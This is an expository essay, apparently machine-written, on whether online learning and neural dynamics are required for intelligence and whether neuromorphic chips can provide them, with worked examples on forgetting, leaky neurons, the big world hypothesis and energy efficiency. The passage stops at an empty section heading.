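# Online learning and neural dynamics as requirements for intelligence, and whether neuromorphic hardware can support them

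## Offline training, online learning, neural dynamics and neuromorphic chips

An artificial neural network is a program, loosely modelled on nervous tissue, that turns an input such as a picture or sentence into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and the network learns by changing these weights. Most of today's prominent AI systems use deep learning, which means networks with many layers. Most of these systems finish learning before anyone uses them. Animals keep learning while they act, and their neurons are physical things whose voltages rise and decay over time. Some researchers think these two differences separate present systems from real intelligence. Many of them also expect neuromorphic chips, which imitate parts of the nervous system in hardware, to remove both differences.

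### Train, freeze, deploy

Developers begin with a dataset and a network whose weights are random. They show the network a small batch of examples, measure its error as a single number, the loss, and use backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. They then adjust every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, until the network does well on test examples they kept aside. Then they stop training and distribute copies of the network with fixed weights to users.

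Large language models follow the same pattern. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes how they are trained on a huge text collection, fine-tuned on smaller datasets, and frozen before release. It reports that developers who received a lot of new data usually started over with a fresh network and trained it on everything they had, which may cost millions of dollars for a language model. *SoftModel* (2026) finds that training followed by freezing is still almost universal, and that the network's topology (which units exist and how they connect) is usually frozen too. Later training can then only select among the functions that the topology allows.

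The training phase depends on having the whole dataset available at once, so that developers can shuffle it. Each batch is then a small random sample of the dataset, and the update it produces is, on average, the one the full dataset would produce. Statisticians call such samples independent and identically distributed, and a stream of data cannot supply them. *cPNN* (2026), a paper on networks for streaming time series, notes that neighbouring points in a stream resemble each other and that training in order of arrival lowers the loss on recent data only. Order matters even within a fixed dataset. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), using a new random order on every pass often works better than drawing examples at random with replacement.

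A network with a single weight w can show the effect. Suppose half the examples have the loss ½(w − 1)² and the other half ½(w + 1)², so the best compromise is w = 0, and each step moves w a tenth of the way toward the value that the current example favours. If the examples are shuffled, w hovers around 0, typically straying by about 0.2. If they are sorted and w starts again from 0, it reaches 0.995 after fifty examples of the first kind. After fifty of the second kind, w is −0.990, and almost no trace of the first fifty remains.

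This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on something new. *Is Continual Learning Ready for Real-world Challenges?* (2024) cites McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work for it. The single weight in the toy case cannot satisfy both halves, but a large network often can. Even then, the network can forget if training on the new data alone moves its weights away from the joint solution. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) gives a first-order condition for forgetting. If g is the gradient of the loss on the new data and g_old the gradient on the old, a step of size η changes the old loss by roughly −η g_old · g, so the old loss falls when the two gradients agree and rises when they conflict.

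### Three meanings of "offline"

People who call deep learning "offline" may mean that it learns from a fixed dataset, that its training ends before use, or that its weights stay fixed during use. All three are true of an image classifier, so the ambiguity doesn't matter in that case.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards. It gathers its own data by acting, as *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasises, so it has no fixed dataset. Yet most such agents stop learning when they enter service. *Position* (2026) argues that they should keep learning, and calls the current practice "train-then-fix", in which the agent runs unchanged until its performance degrades enough to make retraining necessary. Most of these agents are therefore still open to the criticism that they cannot learn on the job, even though they have not been limited to a static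 dataset.

Providers update language models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Training therefore never quite ends, but the weights each user interacts with are fixed between updates.

| System | Learns from a fixed dataset | Learning ends before use | Weights fixed during use |
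|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, trained once | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement-learning agent, trained in a simulator and then deployed | no | yes | yes |
| Language model with periodic updates | yes, a new one for each update | no, it resumes between versions | yes, within each version |
| Network that updates after every observation in service | no | no | no |

Offline training means fitting a network's weights in a separate phase before use and then keeping them fixed. This definition combines the second and third senses, and it applies regardless of where the data comes from. By this definition, a regularly updated language model goes through offline training repeatedly.

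Two neighbouring fields use "offline" and "online" differently. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in "offline reinforcement learning" the agent may not gather data through live interaction, so "offline" means only that the dataset is fixed. Among hardware builders, Buckley, McCaughan and Oripov, writing on optical chips in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), define online learning as any training that involves measurements on the physical device. This definition can include a chip that is trained in the laboratory and never changes once in use.

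### Learning from a stream

In the debate about intelligence, online learning means updating the system after each observation, before the next one arrives. Continual learning means learning from a changing sequence of data or tasks while keeping earlier knowledge. The two overlap, but according to *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* (2023), continual learning assumes that the source of the data changes, while online learning does not require this. For example, a filter that adjusts after every message from an unchanging source learns online, while a network that trains overnight on each month's new products learns continually, but in batches. *Online Learning* (2018) observed that most studies of continual learning used batches, so a good result in continual learning may provide no evidence about whether a system can learn from one observation at a time.

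*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines its subject as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Under this definition, whether an agent needs to keep learning depends on the problem it faces. In some problems, an agent can find a solution and keep using it, so it loses nothing if it stops learning.

*Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists three main remedies for forgetting. Researchers can penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, add new parts to the network for new tasks, or store past examples and train on them again (replay). Many of these methods need several passes over the data or a lot of storage, so they are awkward for a system that sees each observation once. A less demanding compromise is the frozen feature extractor, a network trained in advance and kept fixed,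 whose outputs feed a small part that still learns. This reduces forgetting because less of the system can be overwritten, but most of its knowledge still comes from offline training. Experiments that use a frozen extractor therefore provide little evidence about whether a whole network could learn online.

All these methods trade stability, the retention of old knowledge, against plasticity, the capacity to learn new things. After long training, a network's ability to learn can decline, and this could happen even if it remembered everything it had learned before. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, which concerns performance on old examples.

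### Weights and state

A network's weights are its stored connection strengths, and its state is the short-lived activity or memory that changes with every input. An image classifier carries no state from one picture to the next, so earlier pictures don't affect how it processes later ones. In a language model, the text already in the input affects how the model handles the next word, and a few worked examples in that text can enable it to perform a new task. Researchers use the term in-context learning when a model adapts to examples or notes in its input without changing its weights. The adaptation lasts only while that text remains in the input.

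A neural network can learn a surprising amount by changing its state, without changing its weights. *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019) describes networks with fixed connections that learn new patterns of activity over time. It predicts that biological networks could hold even complicated patterns without changing their synapses, the junctions between neurons.

Engineers can also add lasting memory outside the network. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory system on 97 simulated bank-customer tasks. The language model's weights never changed. After each attempt the model wrote down a rule, and it could search the accumulated rules during later attempts. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate, averaged over four rounds, was 39.7 per cent, against 24.8 per cent without the memory.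 Each round repeated the same tasks, so much of the gain may be recall of known solutions. Even so, the rules persist as weights do and reach the network as input, so anyone who says that a system with frozen weights cannot learn has to decide whether storing and using such rules counts as learning.

### Neurons that evolve in time

Neural dynamics means computation by neuron states that evolve in time under differential or step-by-step update equations. The standard small example is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

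τ dv/dt = −(v − v_rest) + RI

v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, v_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back toward rest, and the second is the drive from the input. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, which is a brief all-or-nothing event, and then v resets.

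Take τ = 20 ms, a constant drive RI = 20 mV and a threshold 15 mV above rest. Starting from rest, the voltage follows

v − v_rest = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20)) mV, with t in milliseconds.

The voltage reaches the 15 mV threshold when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, so the first spike comes at t = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 ms. If the voltage resets to rest and the drive continues, the neuron fires about 36 times a second. With a drive of 14 mV it never fires, because the voltage levels off below the threshold. If the original 20 mV drive stops after 20 ms, the voltage has reached 12.6 mV and falls to 4.7 mV over the next 20 ms. A second input during that time would arrive while the neuron was still partly charged. The voltage therefore stores a memory of recent input, but only for tens of milliseconds.

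A digital machine can do the same calculation in steps. With 1 ms steps, the voltage above rest at each step is 0.95 times its previous value plus 1 mV, and the neuron crosses the threshold on step 28.

None of this involved changing a weight. Weights enter the equation through the current I, which in a network is the sum of incoming spikes, each scaled by the weight of its connection. A spiking neural network is made of such units, which integrate input over time and send brief events when they cross a threshold. Without the threshold and reset, the equation still describes a neuron with dynamics, but those dynamics are smooth, so an argument for neural dynamics is not necessarily an argument for spikes.

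Engineers often train spiking networks offline by backpropagation, using a smooth function in place of the abrupt jump at the firing threshold. The alternative is a local learning rule, which updates each connection's weight using only signals available at that connection. A three-factor rule combines the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron, and a broadcast signal such as reward. Because rewards usually come late, many such rules keep an eligibility trace at each connection, a decaying record of its recent activity that is used when the signal arrives. With a time constant of one second, 61 per cent of the trace remains after half a second, whereas a membrane voltage with a 20 ms time constant would have decayed almost to zero.

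### What makes a chip neuromorphic

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, named the field and made its first argument, which was about energy. In his 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, he estimated that the brain was a billion times more efficient per operation than the digital technology of the day. He traced the inefficiency to the design of digital systems rather than to single transistors. Charging wires lost a factor of about 100, and switching some 10,000 transistors for each operation lost another factor of 10,000. Mead proposed keeping data local and using the physics of the device to do arithmetic. Currents that meet at a wire add up, and a capacitor integrates current over time, much as the membrane does in the equation above.

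These circuits store state as charge on ordinary nodes, which changes with the signal, and weights as charge on "floating gates", pieces of silicon sealed in insulating oxide that hold their charge indefinitely. Mead used both in a silicon retina, a chip that compares the light at each point with an average over its surroundings. An early version turned uniform light into a random pattern because no two transistors are identical. In a later version, ultraviolet light let charge leak on and off the floating gates until the differences evened out, which Mead called the simplest form of learning. Learning was therefore first used in neuromorphic engineering to correct for mismatched transistors. Mead expected the same mechanism to lead to systems that learn about their environment.

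*Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants* describes how the term has since widened to include digital and mixed designs and even software. Neuromorphic hardware now means chips that copy features of nervous systems, chiefly memory beside computation, event-driven signals and neurons with internal state. Digital chips calculate the neuron equations with ordinary logic. According to Furber (2023) in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, they behave repeatably and can use the most advanced manufacturing, while analog chips, which descend from Mead's, have an intrinsic energy advantage. A third family stores weights in memristors, devices whose resistance holds a value that voltage pulses can change. Leon Chua proposed the memristor in 1971 and HP Labs demonstrated one in 2008, according to *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing*.

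Specialists disagree on whether to include learning in descriptions of neuromorphic systems. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, count "dynamic and local learning" among five advantages of these systems. Muir and Sheik (2025), in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, characterise the devices by continuous real-time operation and sparse events, but not by learning.

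A neuromorphic chip can have neural dynamics without learning online. On-chip learning means that the chip itself computes and stores weight updates during use. *BrainFreeze* compares five large systems and lists no on-chip learning for two of them, IBM's TrueNorth and Stanford's Neurogrid, though both run integrate-and-fire neurons. Heidelberg's BrainScaleS has one built-in learning rule, which adjusts a connection according to the relative timing of spikes, while the rule is variable on Manchester's SpiNNaker and Intel's Loihi. TrueNorth's training is entirely offline, since *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes its weights as coming from training on conventional computers.

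Online learning is also possible without neural dynamics. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, sketches an analog array that multiplies inputs by stored weights and adds the results, then sends errors backward through the same transistors so that each cell can correct its own weight. The units don't need the evolving voltage of integrate-and-fire neurons. Mead calls the design "quite speculative", but ordinary graphics processors can already combine online learning with units that lack such dynamics, by training a plain layered network on one example at a time.

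### The three claims

A property may be necessary for intelligence, or it may only be useful, as when Dohare and colleagues say that deep-learning systems would be much more powerful if they could learn continually. It may also just provide the same ability more efficiently, which was Mead's original case for neuromorphic circuits. Published arguments shift between these claims, but evidence that a property is useful or improves efficiency does not show that it is necessary.

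The first claim is that online learning is necessary for intelligence. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a static model assumes the world stays as it was during training. *Bayesian Continual Learning via Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) adds that offline learning poorly reflects how biological intelligence works.

The second claim is that intelligence requires neural dynamics. On this view, an intelligent system must compute through states that evolve over time, and a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs is not enough, however large it is. van Gerven (2025) comes close to this claim in *Neuromorphic Intelligence*, which proposes dynamical systems theory as the common foundation for natural and artificial intelligence, with intelligent behaviour arising from the dynamics of physical substrates.

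The third claim is that neuromorphic hardware can provide both online learning and neural dynamics. *CLANE* (2026) presents such hardware as a natural candidate for continual learning at low power, but notes that most evaluations still run in software simulation. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) want future general-purpose AI to have brain-like plasticity and spikes. They list lifelong plasticity without catastrophic forgetting among the field's four critical challenges.

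## Theoretical arguments for and against the two requirements

The main theoretical argument for online learning comes from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and is based on comparing the size of the world with the size of any agent in it. Arguments for neural dynamics start from the fact that thinking and acting take time. The standard replies from computer scientists are that a network can learn without changing its weights and that a digital computer can simulate continuous dynamics.

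### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton published the big world hypothesis in 2024. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports it, the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, the two men use this to explain why agents must keep learning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

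1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents.
2. An agent therefore cannot store the best action for every situation, and has to rely on rough approximations.
3. An approximation that suits one part of the world suits other parts badly.
4. Agents move around, and the world changes.
5. So an agent has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part of the world it is in.

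Researchers call this constant adjustment "tracking." Javed supports the first premise by noting that two equally complex systems could never fully model each other. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), which announced a talk by Javed, states the second premise more technically: the agent cannot represent the optimal value function (the future reward to expect from each situation) or the optimal policy (the rule for choosing actions).

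In the one-weight network described earlier, whether tracking helps depends on how often the right value of w changes. Suppose that value is 1 in one region and −1 in another, and the agent cannot tell which region it is in. The best fixed weight is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 everywhere. A learner that moves w a tenth of the way toward the right value at each step has an average squared error of about 0.21 if it spends 100 steps in each region. If it changes region every 10 steps, the average is about 1.02, slightly worse than with the fixed weight. An agent with two weights and a signal that identifies the region could learn both values, stop learning, and then make no errors.

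The argument therefore requires a large world, an agent too small to store what it needs, and conditions that last long enough for recent experience to be a good guide. Tracking in this example is also catastrophic forgetting, since the agent overwrites what it knew about the last region. This is sensible only because the agent has no room to store what it knows about both regions. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon et al., 2024) describes the same predicament, in which a small agent in a big world has to choose what information to keep.

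Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turn the idea into a theorem. They model the agent as a finite machine running inside a larger computation. Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can in principle run any program. An agent inside such a world always has less capacity than the world, however large the agent grows. They then give it a goal called interactivity:

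interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. No general method can compute K, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. Interactivity is then the error the agent would make if it stopped learning now, minus the error it makes if it continues to learn. They prove that if an agent whose goal is to maximise interactivity stops learning, it does worse than it could.

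That result follows almost directly from the choice of goal. A frozen agent makes the same error in both terms, so it scores zero. In one of their tests the agent observes only its own actions, so the need to keep learning comes entirely from the goal. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees. Lewandowski and colleagues connect interactivity with adaptive ability in general through the "interactivity thesis", which they call a "thesis" to mark it as speculative. Their formalism also treats the agent's internal state as its parameters, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the weights have to be what keeps changing.

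Another difficulty is that agents grow. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses a decision-maker with limited memory and finds that growth rates matter more than absolute size. If its resources grow faster than the world's complexity, its lowest achievable loss falls to zero. Otherwise, the memory available for each state of the world does not increase, and under a further assumption, performance eventually deteriorates even though total memory is larger.

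Researchers disagree about which case describes the real world. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Javed and Sutton expect the world to become more complex as computing power grows, so that agents never catch up. Huh and colleagues proposed the opposing view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024. It holds that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer functions can solve them all, so large models converge on the function that generates reality. An agent trained on such a model should then work in the real world without further training. The two sides differ on how far the world can be compressed, and neither has a proof.

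Even a model that had converged in this way would lack current facts. In the interview, Sutton gives the example of what the interviewers are thinking at that moment, which no training set could contain. This is a good argument for taking in new information, but short-term memory can hold such information as well as weights can.

The interviewers also raised self-driving cars, which some companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers build the simulator, find where it differs from the road, and fix it, and he asked why the agent should not do this itself. The exchange weakens the claim that online learning is necessary. Someone has to keep learning after the car is in service, but if engineers can do that and install the results, the car does not have to. Javed also counts the coding tool Cursor as an example of continual learning, because it gathers data from many users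 and then updates its autocomplete model in one batch. He criticizes this approach as inefficient and says one user cannot teach the model something specific without competing with everyone else's data, but these criticisms concern efficiency and usefulness rather than necessity.

### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents must learn continually from their own experience to go well beyond human ability. They say that AI developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, and that this data does not contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. They also argue that any fixed method of generating artificial data will fall behind as the agent improves, whereas data from the agent's own actions will improve with it.

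Silver and Sutton's conclusion is about superhuman ability. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, so they do not claim that a system trained once on human data has no intelligence.

Silver and Sutton's evidence also supports learning from self-generated data better than it supports continuing to learn after training. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from DeepMind, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another hundred million by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that learning from such data works, but a developer can collect the data during training and then stop. AlphaZero, which Silver and Sutton credit with new strategies in chess and Go, learned by playing against itself and then played its matches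 with fixed weights, so it did not need to keep learning during them.

They have a better argument for continuing to learn. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would reason in Newtonian terms. People got past each stage by making predictions and testing them against the world. An agent that can't do this will, they say, become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* similarly objects that supervised learning treats cognition as a one-time process. Knowledge does need continued experiments to grow, but the argument doesn't depend on how often a model learns from them. A laboratory could meet this need by retraining its model every month on the latest results. The argument therefore supports continual learning, but not specifically updating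 after every observation.

Researchers who accept the argument disagree about how much prior knowledge an agent should start with. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says that Silver's company trains agents with no human data and no pre-training. Sutton says in the podcast that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and Javed accepts any amount of pre-training, provided that learning continues afterwards. Neither Sutton nor Javed makes special hardware a condition. Silver and Sutton wrote that today's technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation.

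### Learning with fixed weights

All these arguments say that something in the agent must keep changing. They do not show that it must be the weights. In 1990 Cotter and Conwell pointed out that a network with fixed weights can carry out a learning algorithm in its state, and the one-weight example is enough to see how. Replace w by the activity s of a unit that feeds back into itself, and call the current target y:

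s_new = 0.9 s + 0.1 y

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 never change, yet s follows exactly the path that w did, so an observer who saw only the outputs could not tell which network was changing its weights. This unit is also a leaky neuron of the kind described earlier, with different constants.

The construction extends to learning a relationship between an input x and an output y. Let the network predict y as s·x, and update its state by

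s_new = s + η (y − s·x) x

This is gradient descent on the prediction error with a fixed step size η, applied to an activity instead of a weight. The update requires the network to multiply its activities together, which ordinary layers can approximate to any desired accuracy over a limited range. Such a network can be trained instead of designed by hand. In later work on learning to learn, researchers train a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into themselves) on many tasks, so that slow training finds fixed weights whose state updates learn new tasks quickly. In-context learning in language models may work in a similar way, but this has to be tested experimentally.

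Silver and Sutton accept this. In a footnote to their paper, they write that an agent may adapt "by any means", and give changing a network's weights and adapting in context as examples. They also note that a language model can in principle act as a universal computer, because it can write to its own context and read it back. A year later, asked whether assistants that remember their users are learning, Sutton answered that "their weights never change". He seemed to treat this as decisive, but under the footnote's definition, fixed weights don't rule out learning.

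Javed gives a more careful answer in the Sequoia Capital interview, acknowledging that context changes a model's state and that the model has already learned how to use the information in that state. But sometimes the brain has to replace something it has relied on for twenty years. People who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

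This is a limitation of small, short-lived states, but it does not refute Cotter and Conwell. A state could be large and last for years, and it would then do the job that people usually give to weights. The useful questions are how much a system can store while it runs, how long the storage lasts, and how good its fixed learning procedure is. Present language models may do badly on all three, but that would not show what systems with fixed weights can do in principle.

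### Cognition as a dynamical system

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the second requirement its best-known form in the 1990s. His dynamical hypothesis, quoted in *The third contender* (Eliasmith, 1996), is that natural cognitive systems are dynamical systems of certain kinds and that dynamics is the best way to understand them. A dynamical system here is a set of quantities that change together over time, each affecting the others, under differential equations. Van Gelder and Robert Port argued that bodies and environments are essentially temporal, and that explaining how a mind interacts with something temporal requires describing the relevant part of the mind in dynamical terms too. Since minds constantly interact with bodies and environments, they concluded that minds need a dynamical description.

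A standard example is a model of finger-wagging by Scott Kelso and colleagues. If φ is the difference in phase between a person's two index fingers, the model says

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Two patterns are steady: moving in phase (φ = 0) and moving in antiphase (φ = π). Near φ = π, a small disturbance grows at the rate a − 4b, so antiphase movement is stable only while b is greater than a/4. As people wag their fingers faster, b/a falls, and when it reaches 1/4 the movement switches from antiphase to in phase, as it does in real people. The equation predicts this switch without any step in which the brain decides to change pattern, which makes it easy to see why van Gelder found this sort of explanation attractive.

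Eliasmith objects that the hypothesis is either too broad or too narrow. Taken literally, "dynamical" describes any system that changes over time, including a desktop computer running an image classifier. To avoid this, supporters specify continuous systems with few variables and no internal representations. But theirs is not the only approach that can model behaviour over time, since neural-network researchers had already modelled rhythmic behaviour such as swimming. Eliasmith also complains that some dynamical accounts of the mind only redescribe behaviour in new terms, for example when psychologists equate mathematical chaos with anxiety or with creativity.

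The hypothesis covers only natural cognitive systems, such as people and squirrels. Even if it is entirely true of them, it doesn't establish necessity, because a machine might be intelligent in some other way.

Monaco, Rajan and Hwang (2021), in *A brain basis of dynamical intelligence for AI and computational neuroscience*, start instead from the purpose of intelligence, which they take to be adaptive behaviour. This gives them an argument that could apply to machines. They write that the right act at the wrong moment is as deadly as the wrong act, so the brain must read and update its knowledge quickly. Rebuilding the pattern of connections each time would use too much energy, so the brain needs a faster medium. They propose temporal dynamics, especially oscillations nested inside slower oscillations, which could call up stored memories in sequence and open channels between distant brain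 areas.

The premise about timing is hard to dispute, but it shows only that an intelligent system must meet deadlines, which a program with a clock can do. The fastest sustained rhythms that Monaco and colleagues discuss, gamma oscillations, run at 30 to 100 cycles a second, so a digital controller that updates every millisecond gets at least ten steps in each cycle. The argument also moves from "some faster medium" to oscillations by ruling out alternatives, but it rules out only one. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that neuroscientists cannot yet write down equations that would explain intelligence.

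The same paper challenges the first requirement, stating that animals learn "continually, but not continuously". In an experiment with rats on circular tracks, cells in the hippocampus that signal location began responding to new places after moments when the rat paused and scanned with its head and the cell fired unusually strongly. The cell then responded at that place on the next lap. If animals learn largely in such bursts, a strict rule of one update per observation is a poor description even of the brain.

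The brain shows that a system with neural dynamics and lifelong learning can be intelligent, but not which of its properties intelligence depends on. Those two occur together with all its other properties, such as using glucose and consisting mostly of water. Monaco and colleagues agree that not every biological detail matters, and Sutton calls animal learning an inspiration but not a constraint. Brain features are still a reasonable place to look for a good design, particularly when nobody has a better one.

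### van Gerven's framework

Marcel van Gerven's *Neuromorphic Intelligence* is more useful for testing the second requirement, because it defines intelligence before asking how to build it. An agent a acts in an environment e and collects a reward r(t) at each moment. Its expected return in that environment is

J_e(a) = E[ ∫ e^(−λt) r(t) dt ]

where the integral runs from the present into the indefinite future, λ sets how heavily later rewards are discounted, and E takes the average over chance events. The agent's intelligence J(a) is the average of J_e(a) over environments drawn from a distribution p_E. An intelligent agent is therefore one that does well on average across many environments.

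Whether such an agent has to learn depends on p_E. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers 100 times and scores one point for each correct choice. In half the environments the left lever is always correct, and in the other half the right lever is. An agent that always pulls left averages 50 points. An agent that tries left once and switches if it scores nothing averages 99.5, and it can stop learning after that first pull. Now suppose the correct lever changes with a probability of 1 per cent before each pull. The accuracy of an agent that settled after its first pull would drift toward chance. An agent that switched after every failure would keep adapting with a fixed rule and one bit of memory, and would choose correctly 99 per cent of the time once it had found the correct lever.

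The definition doesn't include neural dynamics. J(a) depends on the rewards an agent collects, and two agents that do the same things at the same times collect the same rewards, whatever they are made of. In the discussion, van Gerven describes intelligence slightly differently, as the ability to adapt to changing circumstances. This description includes adaptation but still not differential equations.

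The equations enter in the account of how an agent works. van Gerven divides the agent's state into variables α, which carry out inference (turning observations into actions), and variables φ, which carry out learning. Leaving out noise, both follow equations of the same form:

dα/dt = f_α(x)
dφ/dt = f_φ(x)

where x is the combined state of the agent and its environment. Learning differs from inference only in being slower. In an animal, α would be the activity of neurons and φ the strength of their connections. The system never switches from a training phase to a working phase, since it learns simply by running.

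This elegant description of online learning removes the distinction Sutton draws between weights and everything else. If learning is whatever changes slowly and improves behaviour, then a long-lasting state in a network with fixed weights counts as learning. Van Gerven's framework and Cotter and Conwell's reply support each other on this point.

In a small demonstration, a network of two neurons had to keep a particle near a target while random forces pushed it around. The particle wandered when the network's parameters were fixed and untrained. When the parameters changed under a noise-based learning rule, the network learned to keep the particle near the target. Van Gerven also used artificial evolution to breed controllers for 50 generations. The best one had internal state but only constant coefficients, so it controlled the particle without a learning rule.

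This task requires neither property. The particle obeys linear equations, the penalty is quadratic, and the agent sees position p and velocity v exactly. For problems like this, textbook control theory gives the best controller in closed form. With van Gerven's constants, and ignoring the network's limit on how hard it can push, the best force is

u = −3p − 2v

That is a fixed mapping from input to output, with no state and no learning. Deriving it requires the particle's equations, which van Gerven's network did not have, so learning was useful. The example shows that a dynamical system can learn while it acts, but not that an intelligent agent has to be such a system.

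van Gerven does not really argue for necessity either. The paper calls it "a key assumption" that intelligent behaviour must emerge entirely from a system following its physical equations. Most of its case for changing course concerns sustainability. It says that large networks use vast resources and produce substantial carbon emissions, and cites a projection in which the energy cost of computing approaches the world's total energy production by 2050. It adds that such costs concentrate AI in large companies. The claims about capability are much shorter. van Gerven writes that the human brain remains superior in reasoning and in adapting to real-world settings, but offers no comparison to show that dynamics are the reason. The statement also dates from 2025, and AI reasoning has moved quickly since. The sustainability argument does not depend on it.

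### Simulating continuous dynamics

A digital computer can approximate the solution of a differential equation as closely as needed by taking smaller time steps. For example, the voltage of the leaky neuron from earlier is 12.642 mV above rest after 20 ms of steady input. Steps of 1 ms give 12.830 mV, steps of 0.1 ms give 12.661 mV and steps of 0.01 ms give 12.644 mV. Making the steps ten times smaller reduces the error about tenfold but requires ten times as many steps. Better numerical methods reach the same accuracy with fewer steps.

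Chaotic systems are harder to follow because small errors grow exponentially, and Monaco and colleagues describe brain oscillations as weakly chaotic. If an error grew by a factor of e every 10 ms, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³ in a second, so the computer would have to carry about 43 extra digits to follow the exact path. But neurons are noisy, and the noise is far larger than the forty-third digit, so a brain started twice from the same state would not repeat its path. Anything a brain can do reliably therefore cannot depend on details that its noise destroys, and a simulation can leave those details out.

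van Gerven accepts most of this. The paper says that many different materials can realise the same equations, including digital silicon, and it recommends conventional computers for testing neuromorphic agents. The particle experiments themselves ran as numerical simulations. It does warn that results from simulation may not carry over to a physical chip, because of limited numerical precision and stray currents that the model leaves out. That is a difficulty for people who build the chips, and it gives no reason to think that the simulated agent was any less capable.

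Both van Gerven and Monaco et al. define intelligence by what an agent achieves through its behaviour, and a simulator connected to motors and sensors does act. The objection that a simulated mind would not be a real one, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet, therefore does not apply here, though it may matter for some other questions about minds.

### Memory, deadlines and energy

The replies are weaker against claims about limited resources. A memory of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B histories. An agent that needs to distinguish more than that must discard something, and what is worth keeping may change over time. This holds whether the bits are weights, neuron activity or notes in a language model's context. The big world hypothesis is therefore a strong argument that small agents with long lives should keep revising what they store. It is a much weaker argument about intelligence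 in general, because an agent in a narrow or stable setting may have all the memory it needs.

Deadlines also limit the simulation reply, because a simulation can produce the right answer too late. Simulating a million leaky neurons in 1 ms steps takes a billion updates for every second of activity. A computer that manages 100 million updates a second will reproduce the behaviour perfectly but take ten seconds to simulate each second, which is too slow for a robot trying to keep its balance. A chip whose circuits directly implement the neuron equations avoids this delay. But a faster digital computer would also meet the deadline, so speed is a reason to prefer one machine over another for a given job.

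The strongest argument for brain-like hardware is energy efficiency. van Gerven cites an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, while the El Capitan supercomputer performs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ on 30 million watts. On those figures, the brain does nearly 900,000 times as much per watt. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain because neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so researchers must choose how many operations to count for each spike. If the estimate were a thousand times too high, the brain would still do nearly 900 times as much per watt.

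Sutton and Javed want the same efficiency but expect to reach it differently. Their goal is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts. Javed calls this impossible with current technology, because storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. Sutton expects ordinary progress in computing to make it possible. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needed 2,000 watts today would need 20 then. In five years, the lower end of the range they mention, the gain would be only tenfold. This projection also depends on the doubling continuing and on someone being able to build the 2,000-watt version now, which Javed believes is possible with the right algorithms. If they are right, conventional chips could support a mind that learns throughout its life, and neuromorphic hardware would have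 to compete with them on cost.

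## Mathematical analysis of rules for learning from a stream

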